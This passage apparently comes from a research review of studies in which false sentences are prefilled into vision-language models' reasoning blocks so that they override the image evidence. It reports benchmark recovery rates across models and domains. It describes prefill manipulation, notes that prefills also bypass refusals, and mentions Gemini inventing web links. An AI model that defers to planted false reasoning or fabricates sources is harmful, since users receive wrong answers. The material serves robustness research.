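# Injected reasoning steps that override a model's own perceptual evidence

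## What it means for inserted reasoning to override an image

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video frames as input along with text. Many recent ones write out their reasoning before they answer, in a marked stretch of text called the thinking block. Anyone who controls the text that the model continues from can insert a sentence into that block as though the model had written it. If the sentence makes a false claim about something visible in the image, the model often carries the error into its answer, even on images that it reads correctly without the inserted sentence.

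In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) asked Kimi-VL-A3B, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, about the colour of a cap in a photograph. Given only the photograph, the model answered that the cap was black. When the researchers began its thinking block with one false sentence about the cap, it answered red for the same photograph. When they kept the false sentence but replaced the photograph with a written passage containing the true colour, it answered black again.

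The third run rules out the simplest explanation, that Kimi-VL repeats whatever comes first in its reasoning. The model overruled the inserted sentence when text contradicted it, but not when a picture did. This is one item from a benchmark of 3,000, picked as an illustration.

### Image tokens and next-token generation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented inside the model as a long list of numbers. An image has to take the same form before the model can use it. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes the standard design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts these into the format the language model expects, and a language decoder writes the text. The encoder works on small squares of the image, called patches, and computes each patch's numbers in the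 context of all the other patches. *Ternarization of Vision Language Models for use on edge devices* (2025) describes this step for the small model Moondream2, where the encoded image becomes part of the language model's prompt.

The number of image tokens depends on the picture's size. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the count for Qwen3-VL, a widely used open-weight family from Alibaba, as height times width divided by 16 × 16 × 4, because each patch is 16 pixels on a side and four neighbouring patches merge into one token. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 784 tokens. The same picture becomes 1,024 tokens in Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, a sibling of the model in the cap example. A sentence like "The walls of the bathroom are blue" adds fewer than ten tokens, so the model would follow the image if the number of tokens decided between them.

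Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *From Perception to Cognition* that most of these models encode the image only once, at the start. The image tokens stay in the context, and at every later step the model can draw on them through attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. But the model does not encode the image again with a particular question in mind.

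The model writes its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts over. For the token at position t, the probability is

P(yₜ | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where v stands for the image tokens, q for the question, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ for everything in the model's output so far, reasoning included. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, use the same expression with the earlier turns of a conversation added to the input, and multiply it over all positions to get the probability of a whole response.

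Suppose a model is run twice on the same photograph and question. In one run, the model writes "The cap is red." In the other, an experimenter inserts the same tokens at the same place. The formula for the next token's probabilities depends only on the image v, the question q and the preceding tokens y, which are the same in both runs, so the probabilities are identical. Authorship can show only indirectly, in that the inserted sentence may be one the model would have been very unlikely to write given the picture.

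None of this means the false sentence must override the image, because the trained weights determine how much each part of the model's input affects its output. A model with different weights could read "The cap is red", compare it with the image tokens and write "No, black". Jiang and colleagues observe that models tend instead to treat text already in the context as true. This is a fact about how current models behave, so it has to be measured by experiment.

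A second formula shows how a model can be reliable on its own and still fail badly here. Write r for a complete piece of reasoning and a for an answer. The probability of the answer is a sum over every piece of reasoning that the model might write:

P(a | v, q) = Σᵣ P(r | v, q) · P(a | v, q, r)

The error rate from false reasoning depends on the chance that the model writes that reasoning and the chance that its answer then follows from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model falsely writes "the cap is red" in one run out of a hundred and bases its answer on that sentence every time. Its error rate from this cause is 1 percent, so it would score very well on a benchmark of cap colors. Inserting the sentence into every run would raise the error rate to 100 percent. Ordinary accuracy tests barely measure the second factor for false reasoning, because the model so rarely writes such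 reasoning on its own.

### Prefills, open blocks and closed blocks

The technique for inserting text is the prefill, which *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) defines as text placed at the start of a model's own output, from which the model must continue. Someone fixes the first k tokens of the response, and the model generates freely from the next token, conditioned on the request and all k tokens. Prefills are also known to get models past their refusals, and much of the security research on them concerns that use.

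A reasoning model's response starts with the thinking block, which has a marker at its beginning and another at its end. Whether the prefill includes the end marker matters a great deal.

If it does not, the block is open, and the model continues reasoning after the inserted statement before it answers. Lyu and colleagues used open blocks and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. With an open block, the model can disregard the inserted statement, as happened with one of their items. The image contained the equation 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the inserted statement gave the exponent on the left as 10. MiMo-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, wrote the equation with the 8 shown in the image, worked through the algebra and correctly answered 4, without mentioning the false exponent.

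If the prefill includes the end marker, the reasoning block is closed and the next token belongs to the answer. The model can then recheck the image only within the answer or in the computation that produces its first words. A false statement would probably do more damage in this case, though how much more must depend on the model and on how long an answer the question allows. A result from closed blocks is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would have checked the claim if it could have continued reasoning.

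If the reasoning block is left open, the model can keep reasoning after the inserted statement, but it does not have to. Lyu and colleagues report an example in which Qwen3.6-35B was asked about the length of a boy's hair and given a written description of a short-haired boy in place of the photograph. The inserted statement described his hair as long. The model closed the block immediately after that statement and answered "long".

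Inserting errors gives researchers more control than studying the many errors models make on their own. Lyu and colleagues point out that a model reasoning freely does not always state the relevant visual fact, and that when it does, the wording and position vary from run to run. A prefill gives every model the same claim at the same point, and the researchers know in advance which wrong answer would follow from it.

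### How false reasoning gets into a model's context

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the most direct way to insert reasoning. Their software assembles the whole token sequence, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so it can write anything at any position. All ten models in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark are open-weight. Someone typing into a chat product lacks this control because everything they type goes into the user's turn.

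APIs, through which companies rent out models on their own servers, fall between these two cases. If an API accepts a prefill, a developer can write the opening of the model's turn without having the weights, although providers have begun to restrict this.

The third route, continuing a transcript from another model, requires no harmful intent. An application may start a task with one model and hand it over to a second because the first is expensive or has reached a limit. The second model receives the first model's text in the place where its own earlier output would be. If the first model misread a photograph, the transcript includes that misreading, and the format does not mark it as another model's.

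The fourth route is the model's own early mistakes, which researchers studied before thinking blocks were common in vision-language models. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, LLaVA 1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe images in detail. Whenever a description contained a hallucination, meaning something not in the image, they asked the model a question about it. They also asked the same question separately, without the description. Among questions that the models answered correctly without the description, more than 59 percent of the answers given after it repeated the hallucination. In this effect, which the researchers named multimodal hallucination snowballing, one error in the text leads to others that the model would not otherwise have made.

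Their main experiment was larger and comes closer to the continued transcript. ChatGPT wrote false image descriptions for 4,973 questions, and the researchers inserted these into the conversation as if the tested model had written them. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 fell from 71 percent correct to 15 percent. Every open-source model in the comparison lost at least 31 percentage points when the question asked for a single word or phrase, while GPT-4V lost only about 8. These models are old, and the false text appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation rather than in a thinking block, so the figures are useful as history but are a poor guide to current systems.

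In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues revisited the question by running scripted six-turn dialogues on eleven models. In the third turn, the user asks about something that is not in the picture as though it were. The user refers back to it with a pronoun in the fourth turn, asks for an inference from it in the fifth, and tells the model to look closely at the image again in the sixth.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
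|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 2% | 1% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 51% | 5% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 69% | 63% | 78% |

Each turn poses a different question, so the fall in accuracy from the first turn to the fifth partly reflects harder questions. The false premise also appears in the user's words before it spreads through the history, which mixes the user's influence with that of the earlier text. Still, on the same fifth turn, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5 percent and Seed-1.6, a proprietary model from ByteDance, scored 63 percent, a gap too wide to attribute to difficulty alone. The jump in accuracy at the sixth turn is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lose the image as a conversation goes on.

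### Four sources of a wrong answer

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a black cap and answers "red". The answer alone does not show which of at least four possible causes produced it.

A false statement in the reasoning is one. In the notation above, it sits among the y's, in the model's own output.

Or the user may have said that the cap was red, which puts the claim in q. A model that agrees may be following the user because its training rewarded that. Agreeing with users against the evidence is called sycophancy and is studied in separate experiments. Lyu and colleagues found that a general tendency to trust text too much does not explain both cases. When they moved the same false sentence from the thinking block into the user's prompt, some models became much better at rejecting it on natural photographs and others became much worse.

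A model can also answer "red" because of what it learned in training, even when no false sentence is present. If the cap belongs to a uniform that is nearly always red, the training data make "red" a likely answer before the model sees the image. Researchers can estimate this effect by asking the question without the image, and Jiang and colleagues use such an image-free prediction as a baseline in their correction method.

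Finally, the model may have failed to see the cap properly. Zhou and colleagues trace much of this kind of failure to CLIP, the vision encoder in many early models. CLIP was trained to match whole images to whole captions, which did little to teach it to register fine detail or exact position. Its training data also contained few charts or geometry figures.

To isolate the effect of a false statement in the reasoning, an experiment needs capable items, which are questions that the model answers correctly when no false statement is inserted. On the natural photographs in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, the ten models averaged 82 percent correct without any insertion. Counting the remaining errors would have wrongly attributed them to the inserted statement. Restricting the test to capable items excludes those errors, whether they came from poor vision or from a misleading expectation. The prompt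 contains the question and no claim, which rules out the user's influence.

Lyu and colleagues added a stricter condition, counting an item as capable only if the model also answers it correctly after a *true* sentence in the same position. Even a true factual statement at the start of the reasoning can make a model less accurate. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-VL answered 79 percent of the photograph questions correctly on its own and 82 percent after a neutral sentence that made no claim about the picture, but only 71 percent after a true statement of the fact it needed. Only 555 of the 1,000 questions passed both tests for that model. Without the second test, the count would have included questions that the model got wrong even after a true statement, and a wrong answer to one of those after a false statement might not be caused by the statement being false.

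The filter can let through correct answers that don't come from the image. Each model answered each question once per condition, so a lucky guess can pass. A model can also answer "black" because most caps of that type are black. If it later follows a false sentence, that sentence has overridden an expectation rather than something the model perceived. Questions whose usual answer differs from the visible one would filter out correct answers based on expectation.

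On capable items, the researchers sort answers by what the inserted statement implies. If the statement calls a black cap red, "black" counts as recovery and "red" as adoption. "Green" counts as neither, because it is wrong but does not come from the statement.

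## What models do after a false statement about an image is inserted

In Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, the best of ten open-weight models recovered from the inserted false statement on 84 percent of the photograph questions it could answer unaided, and the worst on 16 percent. The meaning of these rates depends on how the researchers built the questions and which ones they counted.

The 3,000 questions cover three domains, with 1,000 questions each. The photograph questions come from GQA, a collection about everyday scenes, and ask for a colour (706 questions), a material (137) or the state or pose of an object (157). The chart questions come from ChartQA-H, a set of human-written questions about statistical charts; 214 require reading a single value and 786 require several steps. The mathematics questions come from MATH, a collection of problems in seven subjects. GPT turned each problem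 into a picture of a printed page, so a model can find the numbers only by reading the image.

Each question has a true statement and a false one that differ in one detail. For a photograph of a tennis player, the true statement describes the shorts as black and the false one as blue. One chart question asks for the sum of a company division's revenue over two years. The true statement gives the 2019 figure, 0.29 billion dollars, and the correct sum is 0.46 billion. The false statement raises that figure, which makes the sum 0.57 billion. A model that answers 0.57 has taken one number from the false statement and read the other off the chart. GPT and Gemini drafted these pairs, a separate solver checked them using only the image, and people audited the result.

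Each model answered every question under four conditions: with nothing inserted (∅), with a neutral sentence, with the true statement (s⁺) and with the false statement (s⁻). The neutral sentence was "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question." It controls for the effect of inserting any text at all.

Write â(x, s) for the model's final answer to question x after the inserted text s, a⁺ for the correct answer, and a⁻ for the wrong answer that the false statement implies. The capable set C and the two main rates are then:

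C = { x : â(x, ∅) = a⁺ and â(x, s⁺) = a⁺ }

Recovery = |{ x in C : â(x, s⁻) = a⁺ }| / |C|

Adoption = |{ x in C : â(x, s⁻) = a⁻ }| / |C|

Other wrong answers and responses that run out of tokens stay in the denominator, so the two rates need not add up to 100 percent. Each model has its own capable set of 555 to 979 questions per domain, so a model that answers more questions correctly is also tested with the false statement on harder ones.

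### Recovery on photographs, charts and mathematics

| Model | Photographs: recovery | Photographs: adoption | Charts: recovery | Mathematics: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.0% | 12.8% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.7% | 32.6% | 80.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.0% | 35.6% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 57.8% | 38.4% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 57.2% | 35.7% | 87.7% | 69.0% |
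| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.0% | 42.5% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.0% | 50.9% | 56.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.8% | 78.8% | 40.9% | 61.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16.2% | 75.0% | 38.7% | 50.7% |
| Mean | 49.8% | 46.0% | 69.1% | 77.6% |

Inserting a false sentence about a photograph made the average model miss about half of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. With a neutral sentence instead, the models kept 94 percent of their correct answers on the same questions. Inserting text therefore accounts for about 6 percentage points of the loss, and the false claim accounts for the rest.

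Google's Gemma-4-26B is the clear exception. It adopted the false statement on none of the 979 mathematics questions it was capable of answering and on 1 percent of the chart questions, but on about one in eight photograph questions.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to plausibility. A wrong colour is as believable as the right one, whereas a wrong number in an equation or chart tends to produce an odd result and conflicts with printed figures. Models recovered on 74.4 percent of chart questions that need a single value but on only 67.7 percent of those that need several steps, which suggests that the difference does not arise because longer problems give a model more chances to recheck the image. For photographs, recovery was highest for colours, at 51.7 percent, and lowest for materials, at 41.5 percent.

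In the mathematics column, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.1V-9B kept only 78.9 percent of its correct answers after the neutral sentence, barely more than the 75.7 percent it kept after the false statement. Its recovery rate is therefore poor evidence that it deferred to the false statement. Its adoption rate of 17.2 percent is better evidence, because a general disruption would rarely lead to the exact wrong answer that the statement implies.

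Wrong answers outside both categories were also more common in multi-step work. They made up about 4 percent of outcomes on photographs, 11 percent on charts and 8 percent on mathematics. For InternVL3.5-8B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, they reached 19 percent on mathematics. A false number that enters a long calculation can lead to a wrong answer other than the predicted one.

### Kimi-VL's results, and what true statements do

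Kimi-VL-A3B, the model from the cap example, shows how the counts behind these percentages fit together. It answered 793 of the 1,000 photograph questions correctly with nothing inserted and 976 correctly after a true statement. The two groups share 786 questions, which form its capable set. When the researchers inserted the false statement on those 786, Kimi-VL gave

- the correct answer on about 156 (19.8 percent),
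- the answer implied by the false statement on about 619 (78.8 percent), and
- some other answer on the remaining 11 or so.

When the inserted statement was true, Kimi-VL correctly answered 190 (92 percent) of the 207 questions it had answered incorrectly on its own. Over all 1,000 questions, its answer matched the inserted statement 97.6 percent of the time when the statement was true and 80.2 percent when it was false. The gap of about 17 points is a rough measure of how much the photograph still influenced the answer.

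True statements also made most of the other models more accurate. Mean accuracy on photographs rose from 81.7 percent with nothing inserted to 94.4 percent with a true statement, and every model except ERNIE-4.5-VL reached at least 96 percent. This is largely because a true statement on these questions gives the answer, such as the colour of the shorts when the question asks for it.

Deference to earlier reasoning is therefore not simply a defect, because whether it helps depends on how often the reasoning is right. The averages allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. Mean accuracy over all 1,000 photograph questions was 94.4 percent after true statements and 43.4 percent after false ones. If a share p of the inserted statements were true, accuracy would be

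94.4p + 43.4(1 − p)

which equals the unaided 81.7 percent when p is about 0.75. Inserted statements would have to be true three times out of four before the average model did better with them than without. The statements that models write about photographs on their own are probably right more often than that, which may be why ordinary training leaves the tendency in place.

True statements lowered mean accuracy from 86.8 to 82.0 percent on charts and from 95.3 to 89.9 percent on mathematics. In these tasks, the statement supplies only one of the numbers needed, so the model still has to work out the answer, and from an unusual starting point. This disruption seems the most likely cause of the drop, because the neutral sentence also lowered mean accuracy on mathematics, to 88.6 percent. On mathematics, true statements lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 96.4 to 78.2 percent but slightly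 raised Gemma-4-26B's.

### Confidence and model size

Mean recovery was no higher on questions that models found easy than on capable questions overall. Lyu and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct answer, with nothing inserted, for 500 of the photograph questions. On capable questions where that probability was at least 0.99, mean recovery was 47.5 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for all capable questions. If models followed the false statement only when they could not see the picture well, recovery on these easy questions should have approached 100 percent.

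The subsets behind this average range from 25 questions for Kimi-VL to 322 for Gemma-4-26B, so the results for single models are noisy. The probability is also measured on the final answer, after the model has written its own reasoning, so some of the certainty may come from that reasoning and not from the photograph.

A second check, which avoids both problems, uses the 544 photograph questions that all ten models answered correctly with nothing inserted. Their success suggests that these pictures are easy to read. On the capable questions among them, mean recovery was 56.5 percent. Clear pictures help a little, but false statements still produced the wrong answer in about two cases out of five.

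Larger models recover more often, though the gain is slow. Lyu and colleagues compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on half of the benchmark:

| Parameters | Photographs: accuracy with nothing inserted | Photographs: recovery | Charts: recovery | Mathematics: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 59.8% | 14.1% | 44.9% | 73.7% |
| 4 billion | 80.0% | 36.6% | 59.5% | 84.2% |
| 9 billion | 79.0% | 36.8% | 59.6% | 85.9% |
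| 35 billion | 78.6% | 50.4% | 77.8% | 92.3% |

Unaided accuracy on photographs stops rising at 4 billion parameters, but recovery rises again between 9 and 35 billion, so better reading of the pictures can't explain the later gain. Size alone may not explain it either, because the largest model has a different architecture, a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

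Across model families, model size is a poor predictor of recovery. MiMo-VL-7B recovered on 57.2 percent of its photograph questions, while ERNIE-4.5-VL, which has 28 billion parameters in total, recovered on 16.2 percent. The difference is probably due to their training.

### Correct answers that leave the error standing

A short sentence that researchers write and place at the very start of the reasoning is an artificial kind of error. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the errors that models make themselves, and used video instead of single images. They took 100 samples from STAR, a dataset of questions about what a person in a short real-world clip could do or will do next. The clips average 7.8 seconds. The researchers made the multiple-choice questions open-ended so that models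 could not find the answer by elimination.

They started from reasoning that led to the correct answer, removed the filler and split the rest into steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o then listed the contents of each step as entities (such as an object), attributes (such as its colour) and relations (such as where it stands). To create an error, GPT-4o proposed several replacements for one of these elements, each plausible but wrong for the video. The researchers scored every candidate c with the model under test and kept the one with the highest score:

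score(c) = ½ · [P_token(c) + P_sentence(c)]

The first term is the average log-probability of the replacement's tokens, and the second is the average for the whole sentence that contains it. The highest-scoring candidate is the proposed error the tested model would have been most likely to write. Selecting errors this way is the main difference from the design of Lyu and colleagues, who gave every model the same false sentence regardless of how likely the model was to write it.

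The model then continued from the altered reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and placed the error in the first, second or third step. They generated three continuations per sample, and a larger language model acted as judge and sorted them into four types:

- *Contamination*: the continuation accepts the error, invents a justification for it, or wavers between the error and the truth.
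- *Passive reflection*: the continuation describes what the video shows and never mentions the error.
- *Explicit reflection*: the continuation states that the earlier text is wrong and gives the correct fact.
- *Collapse*: the continuation is repetitive or incoherent.

The results for a wrong entity in the first step were as follows.

| Model | Correct answers | Contamination | Passive reflection | Explicit reflection |
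|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-Preview-8B | 36% | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | 50% | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| LongVILA-R1-7B | 41% | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 42% | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues say in their summary that models correct themselves in less than 10 percent of cases. That figure covers only explicit reflection, which never exceeded 7 percent for any model, type of error or step. Models could still answer correctly without it. With a wrong attribute in the first step, for instance, Qwen2.5-VL-7B openly refuted none of the errors but gave a passive response to 49 percent of them, and 48 percent of its answers were correct.

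Many correct answers came with reasoning that the judge classed as contaminated. Keye-1.5-8B answered 50 percent of the samples in the table correctly, but only 8 percent of its responses counted as passive or explicit reflection. Much of the gap arises because the judge is instructed to class a correct answer as contaminated if it mentions the false item at all. For example, if a clip shows someone holding a book next to a sofa and the inserted error turns the sofa into a bed, the answer "put the book down beside the bed" gets the action right but counts as contaminated. Scoring may also widen the gap. The paper describes both a majority vote over the three continuations and a pass@3 setting, which normally requires only one correct answer out of three.

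Contamination in the first step varied with the type of error, ranging from 76 to 92 percent for entities, 71 to 85 percent for relations and 50 to 72 percent for attributes. Zhu and colleagues write that accuracy fell for every model, but they do not report accuracy for the same samples without an error, so readers cannot calculate how far it fell.

They also tested whether repetition strengthens an error, using samples in which the false word appeared exactly twice. Removing one occurrence often reduced contamination by a few points and increased passive reflection, but it rarely led models to refute the error. Judging from the percentages, the groups contained only 11 to 27 samples, too few for a firm conclusion.

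### Five models with the same starting point

Both experiments compare models from different makers, so architecture and training vary together. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, held the architecture fixed. Their five main models are all versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct that different groups had trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training adjusts its weights to favor those that earn a reward. The questions, most of them multiple-choice, come from public benchmarks on basic spatial skills, such as counting objects or judging which of two things is nearer.

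In the Wrong-Think condition, the thinking block opens by restating the question and giving a false report of what the image shows. In one example, the model has to say whether a lamp is above a table. It is, but the inserted reasoning ends with "The image displays that the lamp is not above the table." A program picks the false answer at random from the available options. The model then continues reasoning from there.

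Wrong-Think lowered accuracy substantially, but its effect varied widely among the five models despite their common origin. In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the probability of the correct option fell close to zero. In SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial it stayed relatively high, although the written reasoning of the more robust models often supported a different option from the one they chose. Inserting correct reasoning instead raised accuracy well above the normal level, just as true statements raised it on Lyu and colleagues' photographs.

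To test whether false reasoning merely confuses the models, so that they would decline to answer if they could, Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure" to every question. No model chose it noticeably more often after false reasoning than without it, and SpaceR chose it less often, in 3.4 percent of cases instead of 6.3 percent.

Initial confidence predicted resistance in some of these models and only weakly in others. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a model initially gave the correct option a higher probability on a question where it resisted the false reasoning than on one where it did not. Chance is 0.5. The value was 0.945 for SpaceR, but 0.637 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker. An average over many models, such as the 47.5 percent recovery on near-certain photographs, can hide differences this large.

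The clearest numbers come from an additional experiment on 9,602 descriptions of objects in photographs. The model draws a box around the object each description refers to. The inserted reasoning places that object on the wrong side of the image, such as the left when it is on the right. Zhao and colleagues scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, calculated as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect box scores 1.

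| Model | Change in mean overlap | Relative change | Boxes that moved in the false direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | −0.548 | −80% | 45% |
| VLAA-Thinker | −0.173 | −22% | 40% |
| Video-R1 | −0.087 | −19% | 40% |
| Vision-R1 | −0.056 | −11% | 33% |

The models rank in almost the reverse of their order on the multiple-choice questions. SpaceR, which kept choosing the correct option there, lost four fifths of its overlap here, while Vision-R1 lost the least. A model that resists false reasoning on one task evidently does not always resist it on another.

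The last column suggests that SpaceR did not simply follow the inserted sentence. Its boxes moved in the false direction less than half the time, which is too seldom to explain so large a loss. Much of the loss probably came from errors like the answers that Lyu and colleagues put in neither category, where the false text makes the output worse without determining what it is.

### What the three designs can establish

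The headline figures of these studies are not comparable because the studies classify the same behaviour differently. In the earlier example, the photograph shows a black cap and the inserted statement falsely describes it as red. If a model answers "black" without mentioning red, Lyu and colleagues count this as recovery. Zhu and colleagues count it as passive reflection, so their figure of less than 10 percent does not include it. If the model reasons that the cap is red but still answers "black", Lyu and colleagues again count this as recovery, while Zhu and colleagues count it as contamination. Zhao and colleagues would record a correct answer that is inconsistent with the model's reasoning.

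Lyu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a false statement causes a particular wrong answer, because they count only questions the model answers correctly with nothing inserted. Zhao and colleagues don't apply this filter in their main comparison. On 3DSRBench, one of their benchmarks, the five models answered only 53 to 58 percent of questions correctly with nothing inserted, so many of the errors after false reasoning would have occurred anyway. Questions with only two options are also hard to interpret, because a model gives the same wrong answer whether it followed the false reasoning or merely became confused.

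The video experiment is closer to how errors arise in practice, because each error suits the model being tested and can appear after correct steps. But it has only 100 samples, and its categories depend on another language model's judgement. The strength of Zhao and colleagues' design is its common starting point, which shows that further training alone can make models with the same architecture react very differently. This fits the weak relation between size and recovery across model families.

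A correct answer in any of the three designs does not prove that the model looked at the image again. Zhao and colleagues describe corrections that relied on general knowledge, such as the remark that a kite is usually high in the sky and so unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. Such a correction would fail on a picture of a kite lying on the ground.

### Closed models

Zhao and colleagues also tested four proprietary models from 2025 and early 2026: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All four lost less accuracy than the open-weight models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most robust. The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from how developers currently train open models, not from the task itself.

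The comparison is less direct for these models because the researchers could not write into their thinking blocks. They put the false reasoning in the user's prompt and insisted that the model begin its own reasoning with it. A model that followed the false reasoning may have been obeying the user's instruction, and a model that resisted may have been good at rejecting users' false claims, which is a different ability from checking its own reasoning.

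Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the false reasoning in one response but followed it in another. One question asked whether a printer or a bin was closer to some stationery, and the false reasoning favoured the bin. Gemini repeated the false text, then wrote that the initial assessment appeared to be wrong, described the layout of the desk and correctly chose the printer. When a nearly identical question asked about a computer mouse and a chair, Gemini treated the false reasoning as a premise it had to follow and chose the chair. In both responses, it also invented web links to enlarged sections of the image.

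The accuracy figures for the closed models leave out every case in which a model refused or returned no answer. If the inserted false reasoning caused some of those failures, the models were less robust than the figures suggest.

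## Correcting the same kind of error against text

A model that follows a false sentence in its own reasoning may accept any text already there, or it may be poor at checking text against a picture. Kimi-VL's answers about the cap favour the second explanation, but they concern a single question. Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison across their whole benchmark, keeping each question and its false statement but replacing the image with text that contained the true fact.

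### Replacing the image with a written passage

For a mathematics problem, the text was the problem's original wording, and for a chart it was the underlying data table. For the photographs, GPT and Gemini drafted new descriptions without access to the question. The description of the tennis player, for example, mentions black shorts, a racket with a blue grip, blue netting and a dark blue windscreen. A model whose reasoning begins by calling the shorts blue therefore has to work out which colour in the description belongs to the shorts.

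The comparison covers only questions that the model could answer both from the image and from the text. Each cell gives recovery with the image first, then with the text.

| Model | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% → 96% | 81% → 93% | 92% → 91% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59% → 52% | 79% → 70% | 83% → 88% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58% → 92% | 80% → 85% | 76% → 85% |
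| MiMo-VL-7B | 58% → 97% | 88% → 95% | 69% → 99% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54% → 83% | 74% → 94% | 93% → 92% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46% → 93% | 58% → 79% | 71% → 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% → 95% | 57% → 96% | 85% → 93% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20% → 88% | 42% → 35% | 63% → 67% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16% → 61% | 36% → 41% | 51% → 77% |
| Mean | 50% → 86% | 69% → 79% | 78% → 87% |

On photograph questions, nine of the ten models recovered significantly more often from text. Only five did on each of the other two types, charts and mathematics.

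On photograph questions, the false statement made the average model lose 50 percent of its correct answers when it had the image and 14 percent when it had the passage, so roughly seven tenths of the loss depended on the evidence being an image. On charts the loss fell only from 31 to 21 percent, and on mathematics from 22 to 13. Most of the loss in those two domains remained when there was no image to check, though part of it is the disruption that any inserted sentence causes. The models therefore do defer to earlier text, and ERNIE-4.5-VL does so strongly, but this explains only a minor part of the loss on photograph questions.

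The 36-point gap on photographs is probably somewhat too large. When a description left out the fact in question, the researchers added a clause stating it, and such a clause is easier to find than a detail mentioned in passing. In a sample of 500 descriptions, 110 needed an added clause. The gap between text and image was 48.7 points for those and 30.5 points for the other 390, and the second figure is the fairer estimate. Unclear pictures do not explain the gap, because it was also about 31 points on the 544 photograph questions that all ten models answered correctly with nothing inserted.

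Qwen3.6-35B is the exception, recovering significantly less often with text than with images, for both photographs and charts. In the question about the boy's hair, it accepted "long" when given the passage. When given the photograph, it wrote down the coordinates of a box around the hair, judged the length of the hair inside it and answered "short". InternVL3.5-8B accepted "long" when given the photograph but rejected it when the passage mentioned a short-haired skateboarder. Perhaps Qwen3.6-35B learned in training to locate an object before describing it, which a written passage would not prompt it to do, but one example cannot settle this.

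Even small models can use written evidence. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 recovered on 89 percent of photograph questions when the evidence was text, compared with 37 percent when it was the image. The gap was smaller for the 35-billion-parameter version, which recovered on about 82 percent from text and 50 percent from images.

The test is harder to interpret because a passage states the true fact in words, so the model faces two conflicting sentences. With a photograph, the model has to extract the fact itself before any sentences conflict. Some models may also trust the passage because it arrives in the user's message.

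### Edits to a model's own reasoning

Tests on text-only models give a separate measure of how strongly a model's earlier reasoning constrains it. Researchers have inserted mistakes into written reasoning since at least 2023. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did so with nine open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used problems that every model had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.

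They split each model's own correct reasoning into steps and cut it off at about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length. At the cut, they made one of seven changes:

- adding a correct step written by another model;
- paraphrasing all the reasoning up to that point;
- scattering random characters through the last step;
- replacing the last step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia;
- adding a wrong step;
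- adding an invented mathematical fact;
- replacing the last step with the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

The same model then continued from the altered text eight times. The main measure, majority robustness, is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

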